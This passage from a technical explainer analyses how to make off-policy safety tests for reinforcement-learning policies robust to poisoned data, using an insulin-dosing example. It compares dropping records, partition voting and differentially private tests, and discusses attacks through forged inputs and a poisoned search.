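Economists and statisticians already check how fragile a result is by removing data. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) reports that removing less than 1% of the sample can reverse some results from high-profile economics studies, even when their standard errors are small. Trying every subset is usually infeasible, so the method uses an approximation. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines when such approximations miss a small subset that would change the conclusion. Missing one such subset when certifying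 a safety test could lead to approving a bad policy. IS and WIS avoid this problem when the analyst knows the action probabilities, because sorting finds the worst subset exactly.

### Letting groups of records vote

Partition voting can protect a safety test's verdict as well as a learned policy. The analyst randomly and independently assigns each test trajectory to one of u groups, runs the safety test on each group and counts the passes. As in the vote among policies, adding k trajectories can change at most k of the groups' verdicts. A replacement trajectory goes into the same group as the one it replaces, so k replacements also affect at most k groups.

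Some groups may approve a bad candidate by chance. With 50 groups and a 5% error limit in each, the probability that six or more do so is at most 3.8%, while for five or more it can reach 10.4%. Requiring k + 6 passes therefore keeps the overall error below 5% for any k up to 44 (own calculations). The draws must not depend on what the records contain. Otherwise, the trajectories in a group might not be typical of the policy in use, and the group's 5% limit would not hold.

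Splitting the log greatly reduces statistical power. Fifty groups share the 1,500 days, so each has about 30 days and a safety margin seven times as wide, 1.12 instead of 0.158. A group could approve the good candidate only if its estimate exceeded 1.5, although the true value is 0.6. For half the groups to approve it, each would need about 940 days, or 47,000 in total, and the vote would then withstand 19 forgeries. With that much data, the IS test with dropped records could withstand about 1,760 additions (own calculations).

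Voting has the advantage of treating the safety test as a black box. A forged trajectory with a weight in the millions can dominate one group's estimate, but it still adds only one pass. The analyst can also use a less conservative test within each group. With Student's t-test, half the groups would approve the good candidate at about 100 days per group, which reduces the total to about 5,000 days. But a group of that size has only about ten larger-dose days, so the t-test's assumption that the average is normally distributed is doubtful (own calculations).

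*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) uses a similar vote for conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction needs separate calibration data to decide how large the set should be, much as a safety test needs data that the search didn't use. The defence divides the calibration data into parts, computes a prediction set from each and keeps the answers that appear in most of the sets.

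The median of means is closely related to the vote. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) studies it against an attacker who inspects the data before changing a share of them. The paper shows that the estimator's error is of the best possible order when we know only that the data have finite variance. Other estimators do better on data with few extreme values.

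Their bound is a poor basis for a certificate because they aimed for the right growth rate, not for small constants. The constant is of order 32 at the largest value they allow for one of the method's settings. In the insulin example with 1% corruption, the resulting error limit would be almost 6, although policy values range only from 0 to 1 (own calculation, taking the remaining unspecified factor as 1).

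### Adding noise to the verdict

If the safety test's verdict is differentially private, changing k records multiplies the probability of approval by at most e^(k·ε_DP), where ε_DP is the privacy level for a single record. The user can compensate with a stricter test. For ε_DP = 0.1 and k = 10, the factor is about 2.7, so limiting the error rate to 1.8% on clean data keeps it below 5% under attack. For k = 50, the limit on clean data would have to be 0.034% (own calculations).

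For the IS test, the analyst can add random noise to the average weighted return before computing the bound. Replacing one record moves that average by at most c/n, so Laplace noise with scale c/(n·ε_DP) is enough to make the verdict differentially private. With 1,500 days and ε_DP = 0.1, the scale is 0.033. For k = 10, the safety margin must be 0.33 to cover both the noise and the stricter error limit, which is too wide for the good candidate to pass reliably (own calculations).

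Schrab and Kim describe the same adjustment for statistical tests in general and apply it to the private tests from *Differentially Private Permutation Tests* (2023). Those tests keep their error limits exactly for any sample size, while many other private tests do so only approximately. But in Schrab and Kim's experiments, their own test, which raises the threshold and adds no noise, was always better at detecting a real difference. They also point out that a test without added noise is easier to reproduce. A hospital would want the verdict on an insulin policy to stay the same when someone reruns the test on the same data.

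Differential privacy can also put an additive limit on the damage from poisoning. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* describes tests in which changing one record adds at most δ_DP to the probability of any verdict. If such a test is right 99% of the time on clean data, it is still right at least two thirds of the time after an attacker has changed 1/(10·δ_DP) records. For a safety test with δ_DP = 0.003, ten changed records would add at most 3 percentage points to the false-pass probability, so the limit on clean data would have to be 2% to keep the total within 5% (own calculation).

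General methods exist for making almost any test private. In *The Test of Tests*, Kazan, Shi and colleagues (2023) split the data into groups, run the original test on each and add noise to the number of passes. At ε_DP = 1, their method needs at most five or six times as much data as the original test. At ε_DP = 0.1, it may need 44 to 52 times as much. *Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with the Subsampled and Aggregated Randomized Response Mechanism* (2022) uses a similar method, but Kazan and colleagues report that theirs detects real effects more often.

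Differentially private methods for estimating a policy's value predate the attack on the safety test. *Differentially Private Policy Evaluation* (2016) covers data collected by the policy being evaluated, and *Privacy Preserving Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, Thomas and Miklau, 2019) extends this to data collected by another policy. The 2019 algorithm adds noise while fitting a formula that predicts returns. It protects whole trajectories, which are also the unit of data that the attacker corrupts.

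A verdict based on Xie and colleagues' estimate would have the same privacy guarantee as the estimate. But a safety test needs a lower bound that holds with a known probability on clean data, and their method produces only an estimate. The amount of noise their method requires also depends on constants that their theorem doesn't specify.

### How much data does each version need?

The table shows how many days of data the good insulin candidate needs for about an even chance of approval when the log is clean but the user wants protection against k replaced records (own calculations, δ = 0.05).

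| Certified test | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIS, dropping records | 40 | 370 | 1,490 |
| IS, dropping records | 940 | 1,390 | 2,900 |
| IS with noise, ε_DP = 0.1 | 2,400 | 3,150 | 6,050 |
| IS in 50 voting groups | 27,000 | 38,000 | impossible |

The WIS figures have a weaker guarantee, and only about four of 40 days would include the larger dose. The other settings could be improved. For example, voting with 16 groups instead of 50 would need about 20,000 days for k = 10, still 14 times as many as the IS test with dropped records needs.

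Dropping records needs the least data because it uses the size of each value. Voting treats any group with a forged record as lost, even if the record barely moved the estimate. The noisy test must allow for both k changes and the noise. There is little reason to use voting or the noisy test for a single decision with moderate weights, as here.

Longer episodes increase the amount of data that every version of the test needs. Suppose the calculator chooses ten doses a day and the day's return is their average, so the two policies are again worth 0.6 and 0.4. The largest weight is then almost ten million. Even with the best cap and no protection against forgeries, the IS test would need about 450 million days of data to approve the good candidate (own calculation).

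WIS doesn't avoid the problem, because a few records have most of the weight. A log's effective sample size, or how many equally weighted records it is worth, is commonly estimated as the number of records divided by the average squared weight. For 1,500 days, this is 540 with one choice a day, 70 with three, 9 with five and less than one with ten (own calculations). When the effective sample size is this small, removing a handful of records can remove nearly all the evidence for the candidate. The certificate would remain valid, but the test would reject almost every candidate.

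### When nobody knows k

In the tests so far, the analyst has to choose k in advance, but the version with dropped records doesn't need this. A candidate that passes at some k also passes at every smaller k, so the analyst can report the largest k at which it passes, which is 13 additions for the good candidate under IS. The analyst can conclude that either the candidate is at least as good as the policy in use or more than 13 records are forged. For a worse candidate, this conclusion is wrong with probability at most 5% (own derivation). Someone who knows how the clinic collected its data still has to judge whether 13 is enough.

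Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, reports a similar number for estimates of how well a treatment works. The analyst lists the additional records that would pass routine checks and sets a limit for each source, such as two records per contributor and three per site. The audit then computes the smallest number of additions that could reverse the conclusion. This number is exact if the analyst keeps the fitted models fixed and each source group lies entirely within the next larger one. The audit measures how vulnerable an analysis is to future additions and isn't meant to detect past ones. Limits per source would still give the user of a safety test a more concrete basis for choosing k than a guess about attackers.

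A more ambitious goal is a confidence interval that stays valid under contamination and automatically narrows when the data are clean. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) derives how wide such an interval must be for normally distributed data with a known variance. If the analyst knows the contaminated share ε, the best interval from n records has a width of order 1/√n + ε. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the width is at least of order 1/√(log n), even when every record is genuine.

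On clean data, the two rates are about 0.03 and 0.37 for 1,500 records, and about 0.0008 and 0.27 for 1.5 million. Halving the wider interval would require raising the number of records to its fourth power, from 1,500 to about five trillion (own calculations, ignoring constants). The interval has to stay wide because a contaminated log with one mean can look exactly like a clean log with another mean.

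Even this limited ability to adjust requires knowing the shape of the distribution, and Luo and Gao found that adjustment works better when extreme values are rarer. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) extends the work to counts of successes in repeated trials. With one trial per record, such as a return of 0 or 1, false records only change the apparent success rate, so the data cannot reveal them (own inference). *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) still treats knowledge of ε as critical. It describes how accurate the sets can be and how to compute them as well understood when the analyst knows ε.

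Even a user who knows what share of the data is corrupted can't always compensate by collecting more. If the attacker can replace 1% of the insulin log, the IS test with dropped records needs about 1,660 days of data to approve the good candidate. If the share is above 4%, no amount of data is enough.

No other test could do better if every return is 0 or 1 and the user requires a true value of at least 0.4. If the larger dose really succeeds on 45% of days, an attacker who can alter 4% of the log can turn failures into successes on 40% of the larger-dose days, raising its success rate to 85%. A candidate with a true value of 0.4 then produces the same log as one with a true value of 0.6. With a slightly larger budget, the attacker can make a candidate with a true value below 0.4 look just as good (own derivation).

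### False inputs other than trajectories

The budget k counts only trajectories, but the test also relies on J(πb) and on the action probabilities of the policy in use. Someone who enters 0.2 instead of 0.4 for J(πb) can get a bad candidate approved without forging any trajectories.

Testing the difference between the two policies directly avoids using J(πb). The expected value of (w − 1)·g, where g is a day's return and w is its weight, is J(πe) − J(πb). In the insulin example, (w − 1)·g lies between −0.44 and 4, so the safety margin is 0.140, well below the average difference of 0.2 on the clean log. The user can set k to 22 additions instead of 13 because the range of values is narrower (own derivation and calculations).

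False action probabilities are harder to deal with because they affect every weight. For the patient harmed by the larger dose, the candidate is worth only 0.3. If someone changes the old policy's recorded probability of the larger dose from 10% to 4%, the weight of each larger-dose day rises from 5 to 12.5. The IS estimate becomes 0.42, and the test will approve the candidate if the log is long enough. Every trajectory is genuine, so dropping a few of them doesn't solve the problem. Checking the average weight would expose the change, since it should be close to 1 and is now 1.72 (own calculations). Capping the weights at 5 would also have prevented the inflated estimate, but a user who trusted the false probability would have no reason to choose that cap.

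If the analyst has to estimate these probabilities from the log, forged records can distort them too. In one of Kim's simulated examples, two added records were enough to reverse the sign of a treatment effect if the fitted models stayed fixed, but it took four when the analyst refitted them. For models with certain penalties and capped weights, Kim also derives a conservative limit on how far the refitted estimate can move. That limit covers a single treatment decision, so a safety test for longer episodes would need a similar limit for a whole sequence of decisions.

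### Poisoning the search to exploit the test

Every guarantee so far assumes that the candidate doesn't depend on the test data. An attacker who can read the whole log but forge only the records used for the search can still break this assumption.

Suppose the search could produce any of 100 bad policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing on clean test data. An attacker who reads the test data has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that passes (own calculation). The attacker then forges search records that lead the algorithm to choose that policy. The test data contain no forgeries, so dropping records, voting and adding noise don't remove the bias. Real policies resemble one another, so the attacker would have fewer independent chances, but the principle is the same.

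Ozisik and Thomas leave this attack out because their definition treats the candidate as fixed. But their attacker knows the whole test set, so an attacker who could also poison the search would have the knowledge needed for this attack.

Splitting the log at random after the attack helps only in part. The attacker no longer knows which records will end up in the test data but can still steer the search towards a policy that looks better on the full log than it really is. The most reliable remedy is to choose the candidate policy first and collect the test data afterwards, because nobody can fit a policy to data that doesn't exist yet. For the insulin patient, this would mean waiting several more years for the test result.

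Another remedy is a fixed list of candidates, as in the original insulin experiment. If the user draws up the list before collecting any data, the guarantee holds no matter how the attacker influences which candidate is chosen. With that experiment's 27 candidates, the IS test needs about 1,970 clean days instead of 940, and with a million candidates it needs about 5,250 (own calculations). The list has to be finite, and the search can't go beyond it.

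A third way is to use the partition-voting certificate from offline reinforcement learning. The analyst learns the candidate by a vote and approves it only if k forged search records could not have changed the voted action in any state. Clean search data would then have produced the same candidate, so the forgeries can't make it depend on the test data (own derivation). A certificate for learning therefore helps protect the approval decision against an attacker who has seen the test data. This is practical only if the analyst can check every state, as in a small table.

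### Hidden confounding and changed environments

Other robust methods for evaluating policies assume that the records are genuine but incomplete or outdated. For example, if a patient tends to take the larger dose on days without exercise and the log doesn't mention exercise, the larger dose will look safer than it is. This problem is called hidden confounding, and it occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome. It can't occur if a program picks the dose at random with known probabilities, but it is a serious concern when doctors or patients choose.

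Analyses of hidden confounding typically assume a limit on how far the true action probabilities can differ from the recorded ones. If every weight in the insulin example may be up to 10% too high, the good candidate's estimate of 0.6 could fall to 0.545. That drop is about as large as the allowance needed to protect against 16 replaced records at the cap (own calculations). Neither allowance can replace the other, because one covers a small error in every weight and the other covers a few arbitrary records. Kim makes the same point about treatment effects, where a result can be insensitive to plausible confounding yet change after a few records are added, or the reverse.

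Bounds for a changed environment cover differences between the logged days and the days on which the new policy will run. If the patient's metabolism changes so that 1% of a candidate's days turn out differently, its expected return falls by at most 0.01. An attacker who replaces 1% of the log can move the IS estimate by five times as much, because the largest weight is 5. An allowance for a 1% change in the environment is therefore too small for 1% poisoning, and the gap grows with the largest weight.
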